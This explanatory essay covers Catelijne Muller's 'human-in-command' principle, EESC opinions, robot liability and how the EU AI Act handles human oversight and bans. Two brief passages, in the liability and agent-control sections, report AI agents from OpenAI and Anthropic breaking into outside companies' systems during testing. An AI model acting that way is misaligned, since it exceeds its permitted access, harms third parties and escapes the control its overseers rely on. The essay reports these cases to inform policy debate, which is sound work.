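# Catelijne Muller's "human-in-command" approach to AI and her commentary on the EU AI Act

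## Catelijne Muller and the 2017 opinion on artificial intelligence

Catelijne Muller is a Dutch lawyer who works on European policy for artificial intelligence (AI). Her main contribution is the principle of "human-in-command", which she put forward in a 2017 opinion for the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of the European Union (EU). Under this principle, people should keep control of AI systems and decide whether, when and how to use them. Since 2021 she has commented in detail on the AI Act, the EU regulation that bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others.

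Muller practised law for more than 14 years before she moved into policy, according to the OECD profile *Catelijne Muller*. In the EESC she belonged to the Workers' Group and served as rapporteur on AI, drafting the committee's texts on the subject and steering them to a vote. She also sat on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission from 2018 to 2020. She is president of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI that she founded with Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe. For the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, she wrote a paper on the impact of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to ALLAI (2026), the Commission appointed her in June 2026 to the AI Act Advisory Forum, where academics, companies and civil society groups give technical advice on the law.

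### The committee and its opinions

CESI's *New term of office for the European Economic and Social Committee* describes the EESC as a consultative body of employers, employees and various other interests. Its opinions are not binding and cannot oblige the Commission to propose anything. The EESC writes some opinions on request, as when the Commission referred its white paper on AI to the committee in March 2020. Opinions that no other institution requested are called own-initiative opinions. The EESC decided to write the one on AI in September 2016, when the Commission had not yet proposed an AI law. Such an opinion can raise a subject early and show that employers and unions agree on something.

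The EESC plenary adopted Muller's text on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions, according to the Polish edition, published in the EU's Official Journal as *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017).

The AI Act came seven years later. The Commission published an AI strategy in April 2018, and the expert group delivered its Ethics Guidelines in 2019. The white paper followed in early 2020. Muller drafted the reply, the EESC's *White paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which the plenary adopted that July by 207 votes to none, with 6 abstentions. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, and in September the plenary approved Muller's opinion on it, by what ALLAI called an "overwhelming majority". The EU adopted the Act in May 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, a date that Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) records, but many duties started later.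 The Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, only from 2 August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explained to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

### What the EESC asked for

Muller's 2017 opinion covers 11 areas in which the EESC thought AI raised problems for society: ethics, safety, privacy, transparency and explainability, work, education and skills, equality and inclusion, law and regulation, government and democracy, warfare, and superintelligence. The committee thought discussion of superintelligence was crowding out debate about the AI already in use.

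The EESC wanted a code of ethics for the development, deployment and use of AI, so that systems respect human dignity, freedom, privacy and fundamental rights, along with cultural and gender diversity. Such a code is hard to enforce by itself. The committee also asked for standards for verifying, validating and monitoring the safety, transparency and explainability of AI systems. In the EESC press release *Artificial Intelligence*, Muller compared these standards to the European norms for food and household appliances.

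The committee distinguished internal from external safety. Internal safety concerns whether the system works, which includes whether the algorithm is sound, resists hackers and does not crash. External safety concerns whether people can use the system safely in society, including in unfamiliar or critical situations and when it continues to learn after release. The EESC held that systems should enter use only if they meet detailed requirements for both, and it wanted policymakers, specialists, companies and civil society to write those requirements together. The AI Act later took a similar approach to high-risk systems, which may enter the market only if they meet set requirements.

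The EESC called for a European AI infrastructure because it was worried that Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft held most of the platforms, data and know-how. It did not think that open-source releases by some of these companies guaranteed access for everyone else. It proposed open-source environments in which systems can learn without intruding on privacy, places to test them under real conditions, and good data to train them on. It also proposed European certificates and labels for responsible systems, which it expected to give the EU a competitive advantage on the world market. It gave no estimate of costs or demand to support that expectation.

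Muller, the rapporteur, belonged to the Workers' Group, and much of the opinion is about work. Forecasts at the time of job losses over the following 20 years ranged from 5% to 100%. Muller thought AI was more likely to take over parts of jobs than whole ones. The EESC wanted the EU, national governments, employers and unions to work out together which sectors AI would affect, how far and how soon, and to invest also in sectors it would barely affect. It also wanted workers to help develop the systems they would work with. Part of its concern was the quality of work, since employers could already use algorithms to track staff and assign tasks without human intervention.

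A foresight unit of the European Parliament had listed 39 EU regulations, directives and other texts, in fields such as transport, health and energy, that AI might force legislators to change. The EESC wanted legislators to start that review at once. In the opinion's summary, it also backed the call by Human Rights Watch and other groups for a ban on autonomous weapons. The body of the text is a little more cautious and asks for serious study and consideration of such a ban. The committee added that the planned United Nations talks should also cover AI in cyberwarfare.

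### How much of it the Commission took up

Within a year, Muller was declaring success. In March 2018, Commissioner Andrus Ansip outlined the coming AI strategy to the EESC's plenary, and Muller replied that it fully met the committee's call for EU leadership (EU Reporter, *#EESC backs Commissioner Ansip's outline of forthcoming #ArtificialIntelligence strategy*). In June, after the strategy had come out, she said the Commission had taken her suggestions "almost 100% into account" (quoted in Solal, 2018, *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*).

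This is her assessment of her own work, and the evidence supports a milder version of it. The Commission's strategy of 25 April 2018 aimed to raise the EU's technological and industrial capacity, prepare for changes in work and society, and secure an ethical and legal framework. The strategy clearly overlaps with the opinion, above all in its plan for ethics guidelines. The Commission could not have granted the weapons ban, because states negotiate such bans among themselves.

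The EESC replied to the strategy in *Artificial intelligence for Europe (communication)*. It agreed with the aim of building industrial capacity, offered to help review EU law on liability and product safety, and suggested "a clear, harmonised and mandatory legal framework" for AI. The committee evidently still had to ask for binding rules, but this is weak evidence against Muller's remark, since the 2017 opinion had not asked for a general AI statute either.

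It is harder to tell whether her opinion caused the overlap. Solal wrote that it served as a basis for the strategy, but did not say how the Commission had used it. Others were asking for similar things. In January 2017 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee had already proposed a code of conduct for robotics engineers, in the *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The report also contains a demand that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times", nearly the wording Muller used four months later. The Commission could have got much of its agenda from either source, or from both.

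### The argument against legal personality

The two institutions disagreed outright on whether robots should have legal status. On 16 February 2017, Parliament adopted its committee's report, with amendments, as *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). (The European Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 votes in favour and EU Reporter gives 396; the majority was large either way.) Parliament asked the Commission to study several ways of dealing with damage that robots cause, including giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage. The Commission did not have to follow the resolution, but had to give reasons if it refused.

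The case for electronic personhood is better than its name suggests. Ordinary liability rules depend on finding a human who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. That can be impossible when a robot learns from its own experience and does something nobody foresaw. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985 made producers liable for defective products without fault, but the victim had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Parliament's legal affairs committee also read the directive as covering only manufacturing defects, and behaviour that a robot learns after its sale is hardly a manufacturing defect. An electronic person backed by compulsory insurance or a compensation fund would give the victim someone to claim against. Andrejs Mamikins, a Socialist member, defended the idea in the plenary as a help to victims "when human responsibility cannot be fully attributed"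 (European Parliament debate record, 2017). The committee's report still assigns responsibility, at the present stage, to a human and not a robot.

The EESC rejected legal personality for robots and AI in any form. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. Liability law both repairs harm and deters people from causing it.
2. The deterrent works because the manufacturer runs the risk of having to pay.
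3. Legal personality would move that risk from the manufacturer to the robot or AI system.
4. The manufacturer would then have less reason to take care. Economists call this moral hazard, and the EESC expected it among users of AI as well as developers.
5. People could also misuse the new legal form.

In a January 2019 position paper, the EESC summed this up by saying that legal personality would "hollow out the preventive remedial effect of liability law". The committee gave no example of misuse, but an obvious one is a company that places its riskiest systems in electronic persons with hardly any money.

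The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is not true of every scheme. Manufacturers still have a reason to take care if they pay for the robot's insurance and the premium rises with the harm their robots do, but they have much less reason if they pay a single flat fee at the sale. Parliament left both one-off and periodic contributions open. Among the options for study, it also listed limited liability for manufacturers, owners and users who pay into a compensation fund. That would shift risk in the way the EESC feared, with or without electronic persons.

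Defenders of electronic personhood often point out that the law already treats companies as persons. The EESC answered that with a limited company, a natural person is always ultimately responsible. This is too strong, because limited liability exists so that shareholders do not have to pay a company's debts, and when a company goes bankrupt its victims may get nothing. A weaker claim does hold up. The people who run companies can lose their money, their posts or their freedom, so the threat of liability changes what the company does. A robot has nothing to lose unless a human gives it assets. On this view, electronic personhood is at best a name for an insurance fund, which legislators can set up without making the robot a legal person.

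The committee's members initially disagreed about this. Robohub's *Livestream*, a notice for the plenary debate, mentioned conflicting views on legal personality, and the 159 votes were for the whole text, so they do not show how many members this argument had persuaded. Others outside the EESC shared Muller's view. *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for Parliament's own legal affairs committee, has a section on the "incongruity" of robots as liable legal persons. In April 2018, experts in robotics and AI told the Commission in an open letter that legal status for robots was "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and could breach human rights, as Cuddy (2018) reported in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*. Solal reported that Muller also called criminal liability for machines absurd, because "there will always be a natural person to pursue".

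### Who pays for harm from AI in 2026

The EESC had also asked legislators to find out whether existing liability law was adequate and, if not, what should replace it. The Commission answered in September 2022 with a proposal for an AI Liability Directive. The proposal kept liability with people and companies and tried to make fault easier to prove. According to the law firm Wiggin, courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the system's output. The defendant could have rebutted that presumption. In *Artificial intelligence liability directive*, the EESC welcomed the proposal but wanted clearer legal definitions.

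The plan never became law. The Commission decided to withdraw it in February 2025. In *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, Sasdelli attributes the decision to a lack of agreement and to calls for simpler digital rules.

Victims instead have a revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, it makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, now covers AI and other software, and also lets victims claim for psychological harm. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that in June only about a third of them had published draft bills.

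In October 2026, the European Parliament held a heated debate on whether this is enough. Socialists and Greens wanted the withdrawn directive back. Commissioner Jozef Síkela replied that national governments had been reluctant and that the AI Act and the product rules already cover parts of the problem (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for Parliament, points to gaps in these laws, since fines under the Act punish a company without compensating anyone and victims still struggle to prove fault and causation. Parliament raised much the same difficulty in 2017. Its most famous answer then, electronic personhood, does not appear in reports of the 2026 debate. The argument is now about which companies should pay and what a victim should have to prove, and to that extent Muller's side won.

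Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She is responding to an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Goodwin notes that the revised directive applies to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service. It may therefore not cover an agent that escapes from a test.

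## What human-in-command means and how it differs from human oversight

Human-in-command concerns whether to use an AI system at all, what to use it for, and who can stop it. These decisions come before any harm, whereas liability rules determine who pays afterward. Muller has used the term since 2017, though not always with the same meaning.

### How Muller uses the term

In the 2017 opinion, the EESC recommended an approach in which machines remain machines and people can keep control over them at all times. This means control in the technical sense, so someone must be able to steer the system or switch it off.

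Muller wanted more than that from the start. In the EESC press release on the opinion, she said that people should also command "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives". Her examples were whether we want AI to provide care or make medical decisions, and whether we accept AI that may endanger our safety, privacy or autonomy. The person operating a system cannot settle such questions, which are for society and, in practice, mostly for legislators to decide.

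She sharpened this sense in 2020, in the reply she drafted to the Commission's white paper. The EESC found the paper slightly "fatalistic" because it seemed to assume that AI was coming anyway and the EU could only regulate its use. The EESC urged the Commission always to keep open the option of not accepting a given type or use of AI, which it said was what it had been calling human-in-command. The 2017 opinion had not made the point so generally, although it had backed a ban on autonomous weapons, which is a refusal of this kind.

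When the EU adopted the AI Act in May 2024, Muller's organisation, ALLAI, gave the same idea a new name, "question zero". In *AI Act approved* (2024), ALLAI urged all parties to keep asking whether we want to use AI in a given case at all, and whether it serves the society we want to live in. A hospital or company can ask this about a system that the law allows, but the Act does not require it to.

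The 2017 opinion also applies the term to individual workers, who should keep enough autonomy and control in their jobs and still enjoy their work. The EESC therefore wanted workers to help develop AI for the workplace. It also wanted schools to prepare people for this from an early age.

In 2018, Muller proposed a rule for dividing decisions between people and machines. As Solal reported it, people should make high-risk decisions, possibly with a machine's help, and a machine may make other decisions only if a human can explain its reasons. She is relaxed about automation where little is at stake. In *People need to stay in control with AI*, an interview with the Dutch insurers' association (Verbond van Verzekeraars), she called it very useful to let AI decide when a city should replace a meter.

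These ideas support one another, but none implies the rest. For example, a parliament can approve a system that nobody can stop, and the public may never have wanted a system even if its operator fully controls it.

### Earlier and later uses

The related term "human in the loop" comes from military engineering. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, trace it to 1950s work on control systems, in which engineers treated the human operator as an unpredictable component to be simplified or replaced where possible. They date "human in command", as a term for AI, to the expert group's 2019 Ethics Guidelines, though they note a few online traces from 2017. The EESC's opinion is older than the expert group, so the term did not originate in the Guidelines.

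The principle is older still. By 1991, aviation researchers were arguing that the pilot must be in command of an automated aircraft because the pilot bears the final responsibility for safety. To command, they argued, a pilot must be involved in the flight, informed about it, and able to monitor the automation and predict what it will do. Muller extended command from the person at the controls to the society that decides whether to build the machine.

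In 2019 the International Labour Organization's Global Commission on the Future of Work called for a "human-in-command" approach in its report *Work for a brighter future*. *A human-centred agenda for the future of work*, a Social Europe article from within the commission, explains that this means people, not algorithms, take the final decisions that affect work. This is close to Muller's 2018 rule but much narrower than her "if, when and how".

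### The three modes in the Ethics Guidelines

The expert group described three ways for people to oversee an AI system. *Human-in-the-loop* means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group thought was neither possible nor desirable in many cases. *Human-on-the-loop* means that a person can intervene in the design of the system and monitor it in operation. *Human-in-command*, as quoted by Anderson and Fort, is "the capability to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and the power to decide when and how to use the system "in any particular situation".

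This differs from Muller's own usage in two ways. She treats oversight as one part of command, whereas the Guidelines treat command as one form of oversight. The Guidelines also tie the decision about using a system to "any particular situation", which presupposes that the user already has the system and leaves out the question of whether society should accept it at all.

*Human oversight of AI systems*, published in the legal commentary In Principle, interprets the Guidelines' version of human-in-command to mean that people have general control over a system, including whether to use it at all, but do not monitor individual decisions. In its example, a system decides on pay rises and people control only how it works in aggregate. On this interpretation, the system could refuse someone a rise without anyone looking at the case. Muller's 2018 rule would not allow that if the decision counted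 as high-risk.

Anderson and Fort object that the definition is too general, because it counts every possible relation between humans and AI as oversight and leaves the harder ethical questions about those relations unaddressed. This seems right about the Guidelines. The objection applies less to the option to refuse, since a legislator can decide whether to refuse a specific use.

### What Article 14 requires

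Human oversight in the AI Act means supervision of a system in use. The rules are in Article 14, which covers high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended the Act, left the article's wording unchanged, as the European Commission's *Article 14* shows. Providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

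- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum.

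The table compares Article 14 with Muller's ideas.

| Muller's idea | What Article 14 provides | Who decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Control at all times | People can monitor, override and stop a high-risk system in use | Legislators, for systems outside the high-risk category |
| Society's choice of if, when and how | An overseer can decline to use the system in a particular case | Legislators, through bans, and deployers, before they buy |
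| Workers' autonomy | Nothing specific | Employers, unions and legislators |
| People take high-risk decisions and can explain the machine's | Overseers can interpret and reverse outputs, but the system may still take the decision | Legislators and deployers |

Muller pointed out much of this while the law was still a draft. The agency part of the Guidelines' "human agency and oversight" requirement includes the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, as the online guide *Human Agency and Oversight* explains. In *AIA*, a statement for the German parliament, Muller and Schöppl (2022) complained that the draft left out human agency and assumed AI could largely replace human decisions in areas such as policing, courts and hiring. In *AIA in-depth #3b*, her organisation, ALLAI, asked legislators to reserve certain decisions for people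 and to protect the independence of those who carry out oversight. Article 14 does neither, and it gives no protection to an employee who overrides the system against the employer's wishes.

### The argument for human-in-command

Muller has not set out a formal argument for the principle, but the following premises, apart from the fourth, come from the EESC's opinions:

1. AI systems have no ethical values of their own. People have to put values into them and into the settings where they operate.
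2. The use of AI is a choice. Technology does not take control of us, and governments, employers and unions can decide how to develop and use it.
3. Responsibility for what AI does must rest with people.
4. It is unfair to hold people responsible for something they could neither refuse nor control.
5. So people must decide whether, when and how to use AI, and must be able to control it when they do.

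The conclusion does not follow without the fourth premise or something like it. A legislator could instead make companies pay for any harm their machines cause and let them decide how much control to keep.

The first premise probably matters least. AI companies now train their models to follow written principles, but people still choose those principles. Even a machine with excellent values of its own would not obviously be entitled to decide for us.

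The weak point is the word "people", because the premises show that someone should be in command but not who. With a welfare algorithm, one group of people chooses the system, another works with it, and a third bears the consequences. A city council may be fully in command of a system that scores families who can neither refuse nor understand it. In 2017 Muller proposed bringing unions, consumers and civil society into the decision, which helps only if they have some power over the outcome.

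### Three hard cases

Muller has commented on the first two of these cases, but she did not use the three as tests of her principle or reach these verdicts on them.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay large sums. A risk model had selected applications for review, and the officials who checked them did not learn why an application had a high risk score. The model was only one cause of the harm, much of which came from harsh repayment rules. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

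There was a human in the loop here, with the power to disagree. Muller's 2018 rule is also formally satisfied, because a person takes the high-risk decision with a machine's help. In Solal's account, the duty to explain applies to decisions the machine takes, so a human signature would be enough to avoid it. Muller clearly does not want this result. In the insurers' interview, she described a council that flags her as a possible benefits fraudster and, when she asks why, can only answer "that's what the system says". She objected that the law obliges the council to give reasons. The rule therefore needs to be amended so that officials must also be able to explain advice they have relied on.

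A signature can even make things worse for the citizen. Muller and Schöppl point out that EU data protection law gives a right to human intervention only when a decision is fully automated, and that courts have had to work out what counts as "meaningful" intervention. Article 14 would have helped the Dutch officials, because it requires that overseers be able to interpret the output. But it does not settle whether a state should score its citizens for fraud. Muller and Schöppl thought a state should not, and wanted to ban such predictions.

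Human-in-command lets people refuse a use of AI, which human oversight does not, and the clearest case for this is emotion recognition at work. Suppose an employer uses software that infers from employees' faces whether they are motivated, and a manager can override every result. The EESC found in 2020 that no sound scientific evidence supports reading inner emotions from facial expression, voice or heart rate. If that is right, oversight adds almost nothing, because the manager has no reliable reading to compare with the software's. Testing and documentation do not help much either. The sensible course is to refuse this use of AI, as the AI Act largely does for workplaces.

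The principle looks too strict for an emergency brake that reacts faster than any driver. Braking to avoid a collision is a high-risk decision, so the 2018 rule would leave it to the driver, who would often be too late. Some aircraft raise the same problem, since their controls stop pilots from flying outside safe limits.

The principle still holds if people can exercise command in advance. They decide that cars should have automatic brakes, set the conditions under which the brakes act, test them, and can recall them if they fail. The Polish edition of the 2017 opinion allows for this, since it asks that people be *able* to keep control. But the 2018 rule needs an exception for cases where a human decision would come too late to help. The exception should be narrow, or companies could avoid the rule by making their systems faster. It suits a brake, which does one well-understood thing, but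 not a fraud score, where an official can take a week to decide.

### Over-trust in automated advice

The most common objection to human oversight is that people are bad at it. An early example comes from aviation, where designers added warning devices as a backup for pilots who missed a step in their checks. After the devices had worked reliably for years, crews came to treat them as their main protection, and in some crashes the crew had apparently skipped the check and the warning had also failed.

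The scholar Ben Green applied this kind of concern to government algorithms in 2021. He argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight that policies require, and that such policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) has since reached a similar view, warning that organisations and affected people may wrongly assume that a human will catch every anomaly, and so rely on the system too much. It wants overseers to have enough time and fair working conditions, and does not want organisations to use them as scapegoats when the system fails.

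It is also hard to check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts oversight with documentation or accuracy, for which a regulator can set standards and thresholds. Whether oversight is "effective" depends on what a particular person does in a particular office. A technical standard might help, but it was still under development in December 2025, according to guidance from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025).

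This is a serious problem for Article 14, which asks that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, because awareness is a weak remedy for a habit that even trained pilots fall into. Human oversight can still work, though. Alarms that warn pilots of approaching ground sharply reduced crashes into terrain after 1975, and the pilot still had to pull up. People seem to do better when a machine alerts them to a danger than when they have to watch a usually reliable machine for rare mistakes.

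The objection strengthens the case for question zero. Green likewise proposes that an agency first show that an algorithm is suitable for the task and that the planned oversight works. But the objection is also a problem for human-in-command, because legislators who allow a risky system on the grounds that "a human will check it" are relying on a false premise. They need evidence about oversight as much as deployers do.

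### Competition and the option to refuse

The EU may not be able to refuse a type of AI in practice. If its rivals adopt what it rejects, European companies could lose business and European patients could get worse treatment, until the pressure to give in becomes too strong. On this view, the white paper's fatalism was realistic.

Muller rejects the idea of a race. She told the Verbond van Verzekeraars that the EU is a market of 500 million potential consumers, and that American and Chinese companies must follow its rules to sell there. When doctors complained that privacy law was holding back medical research, she answered that it allows more than they think. Muller and Schöppl add that regulation gives companies legal certainty and that other countries tend to copy European laws.

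These replies are a fairly good defence of regulation but a weaker defence of refusal. A foreign company can meet a safety requirement and sell its product, but under a ban Europeans go without the product, and access to the market does not make up for the loss. The size of the market also does not help a European exporter whose competitors abroad use the banned technology. So refusal is easiest to sustain where the lost benefit is small, as with emotion recognition at work, and hardest where rivals gain a large military or economic advantage. Muller's comparison with aeroplanes and medicines, in ALLAI's 2024 press release, does not remove this difficulty, because societies regulate both rather than refusing them.

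### Control of autonomous agents

The EESC adopted the strong condition "at all times" partly with superintelligence in mind. In 2017 it noted that some experts wanted a kill switch or reset button for AI systems that escape control, and it recommended human-in-command in response. Muller herself doubted that machines would ever have common sense or consciousness.

The EESC's wish to talk less about superintelligence and more about existing AI was reasonable in 2017, when ordinary algorithms were already causing harm. The committee also asked policymakers to watch for leaps in ability that might signal that general AI, meaning AI that can do any mental task a human can, was approaching. But a system can get out of control without being conscious. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity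 tests, after a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A stop button helps only if someone notices in time that it needs pressing. The aviation researchers' conditions, that the person in command be informed and the machine be predictable, are harder to meet when an agent takes thousands of steps by itself.

In November 2026, AI companies publicly debated whether people should keep command. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

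Applied to this dispute, Muller's principle similarly allows people to delegate a task as long as they can take it back. It is less clear whether a society may freely vote to hand over power for good. The choice of "if, when and how" seems to permit this, but control "at all times" rules it out, because people who could never reverse the decision would no longer be in command. The second condition seems better, because later generations would have to live under a choice they did not make. The EESC gave no argument for ranking the two conditions.

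## From ethics guidelines to law: bans and high-risk uses

Muller was one of the 52 members of the Commission's expert group, which gave her a chance to turn the option to refuse AI into policy. Muller and Schöppl list her as co-rapporteur of the group's Policy and Investment Recommendations and co-lead of its Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. They list Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe as co-rapporteurs of its best-known document, the Ethics Guidelines. Muller did not lead the work on the Guidelines, which may help explain why they define human-in-command more narrowly than she does.

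### The expert group's documents and the dispute over red lines

The Ethics Guidelines of April 2019, which were not binding, contain seven requirements for trustworthy AI. They cover human agency and oversight, the system's robustness and safety, privacy and the handling of data, transparency, fair treatment without discrimination, effects on society and the environment, and accountability. The Policy and Investment Recommendations of June 2019 added 33 proposals to the EU and its governments, on subjects such as research, skills, funding and regulation. The Assessment List of July 2020 turned the seven requirements into questions that organisations can answer about their own systems. Before answering them, organisations should assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, according to Insight Centre's *Fundamental Rights*, a page of the online version.

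The group's most public dispute was about uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, was responsible for drafting these "red lines" with another member. He wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that members from industry had objected, and that the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" had disappeared from the text. The published Guidelines use the term "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called this "ethics washing", meaning that industry uses debates about ethics to delay binding law. He still thought the Guidelines were the best of their kind in the world.

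The group partly made up for this two months later, when its Policy and Investment Recommendations called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals, one of the earlier red lines. Muller helped to draft that document, but this does not show that she added the ban. The account of the expert group that she gave the Bundestag, the German parliament, does not mention the dispute. A leaked draft of the Commission's 2020 white paper contained a moratorium on facial recognition, but the Commission removed it before publication.

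### What the Act should ban

In April 2021 the Commission proposed a law that would ban certain kinds of manipulation, social scoring by public authorities, and real-time remote biometric identification by the police in public places, with exceptions. In *Draft AI Act*, Muller and Dignum praised the Commission's courage in proposing bans and asked for more bans. Muller made much the same case in the opinion on the proposal that Parliament and the Council had requested from the EESC, and in her statement to the Bundestag in September 2022. The EESC plenary adopted the opinion on 22 September 2021 by 225 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to the German edition, *KI-Verordnung* (2021).

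The proposed ban on manipulation covered only physical or psychological harm. The EESC replied that manipulation can also harm democracy, for example by changing how people vote, and that AI often selects the target rather than the subliminal technique. It wanted to ban any AI system that aims to alter people's behaviour in ways that may harm their fundamental rights, health or safety, or democracy and the rule of law. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #2* calls the proposal an opportunity to stop a "trajectory towards the Internet-of-Minds". The phrase adapts "internet of things" and seems to mean a network that reads and steers people as well as devices.

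The final Article 5 goes some way towards this. It also bans deceptive techniques and no longer requires the harm to be physical or psychological, but the harm must be significant and must fall on a person or group, so harm to democracy as such does not count. The narrower text has an advantage. Because the EESC's wording does not mention the technique, some authority would have had to decide which changes in voting behaviour harm democracy, and a government should not have that power over its opponents. A ban on deceiving voters, whichever party gains, would meet Muller's concern with less danger.

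Muller wanted the ban on social scoring to cover private and semi-public organisations as well. In the EESC press release *AI in Europe*, she proposed a test to separate social scoring from acceptable evaluation, drawing the line where the information used "is not reasonably relevant or proportionate" to the purpose. Genicot, in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, points out that China's Social Credit System inspired the ban, but that public and private bodies in Europe already score people, for example for credit.

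The test works well in clear cases. A lender may look at an applicant's income and past repayments but not at their political posts. The test is harder to apply when odd data predict well. For example, people who charge their phones late at night might default on loans more often. If predictive power alone makes information relevant, the test allows almost anything, because companies choose such data for their predictive power. "Reasonably relevant" therefore has to mean more than correlation, but Muller did not explain what else it requires.

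The Act now bans social scoring by anyone, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but its test is how people are treated, not what data the score uses. A score is illegal if it leads to bad treatment in an unrelated social context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. Suppose an employer scores staff on how often they chat with colleagues and cuts the bonuses of those who chat least. Muller's test is whether chatting is relevant to the job. Under the Act, the data come from the same context as the bonus, so the score is illegal only if the smaller bonus is unjustified or disproportionate.

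Muller's widest demand concerned biometric recognition, her broad term for AI that identifies, categorises or assesses people from bodily features. The draft ban left out identification from recordings, emotion recognition and almost all use by companies. The EESC wanted to ban biometric recognition in both public and private spaces, with exceptions for authentication, such as admitting staff to a secure room, and for a few health purposes. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for a similar ban in June 2021, but only in publicly accessible spaces.

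The legislators took up parts of this. Article 5 bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and bans inferring traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data. It also bans building face databases by scraping images from the internet or CCTV. Police may still use real-time identification to find certain victims, prevent serious threats or locate people suspected of serious crimes, generally with prior approval from a judge or independent authority. A shop may use emotion recognition on its customers, unless another law forbids it. If the EESC was right that the technique has no sound scientific basis, allowing it in shops is hard to defend, because it is no more accurate there than at work or in education.

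### High-risk uses and the risk of normalising them

The EESC understood the Commission's proposal to allow a risky use if it benefited society and certain requirements could reduce the risk. Muller doubted that the listed uses met either condition. She thought that several had little or no social benefit, and that listing them would make them look normal. The EESC's examples include software that scores or fires workers, and exam software that monitors students' eye movements, keystrokes and background noise.

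Listing a use does not make it legal, however. Employers could already buy such software in 2021, and the Act adds requirements where there had been none. The claim is more plausible as a prediction about how buyers will behave. A provider that has completed a conformity assessment can put the CE mark on its system, and a buyer may take the mark as a sign of society's approval. Muller gave no evidence that this happens. Nobody can test it properly yet, because the duties for these uses start on 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

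The EESC also worried that a permissive EU law might clash with national labour law and collective agreements on dismissal. The final Act addresses this by letting member states keep or adopt rules that protect workers better.

Muller and Schöppl wanted to move these uses from the high-risk list to the banned list:

- biometric identification of one person among many, biometric categorisation and biometric assessment;
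- certain decisions in employment, such as hiring and dismissal;
- predictions of whether people use public services lawfully, such as fraud scores for benefits;
- predictive policing, criminal profiling and biometric lie detection, including in asylum and border control;
- vote counting in elections;
- judicial decisions.

On fraud scores, Muller's position had hardened. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #3a*, an earlier paper, asked legislators only to add them to the high-risk list.

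Her best argument against such predictions is in the EESC opinion's passage on police and border control. The system looks for matches with earlier cases, so people come under suspicion because they share an address, income, nationality or debts with a convicted offender, rather than for anything they did. The EESC thought this endangered the presumption of innocence. The argument is convincing if a match can lead to detention or a refused asylum claim, but less so if it only determines which files an official reads first, because an authority that cannot check everyone has to choose somehow. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, though, selection for a check was the first step towards a false accusation.

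The legislators adopted a small part of the list. Article 5 bans AI that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. AI used for hiring, dismissal and judicial decisions stayed in the high-risk category.

### Decisions for people and the missing requirements

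The demand to reserve certain decisions for people comes directly from the human-in-command approach. The EESC opinion applied it to justice, policing, social services, healthcare, housing, financial services, employment and education, where decisions have a moral side and legal or social effects. Muller and Schöppl reasoned that most AI was technically incapable of making these decisions at a human level, and that it was questionable whether anyone should want it to.

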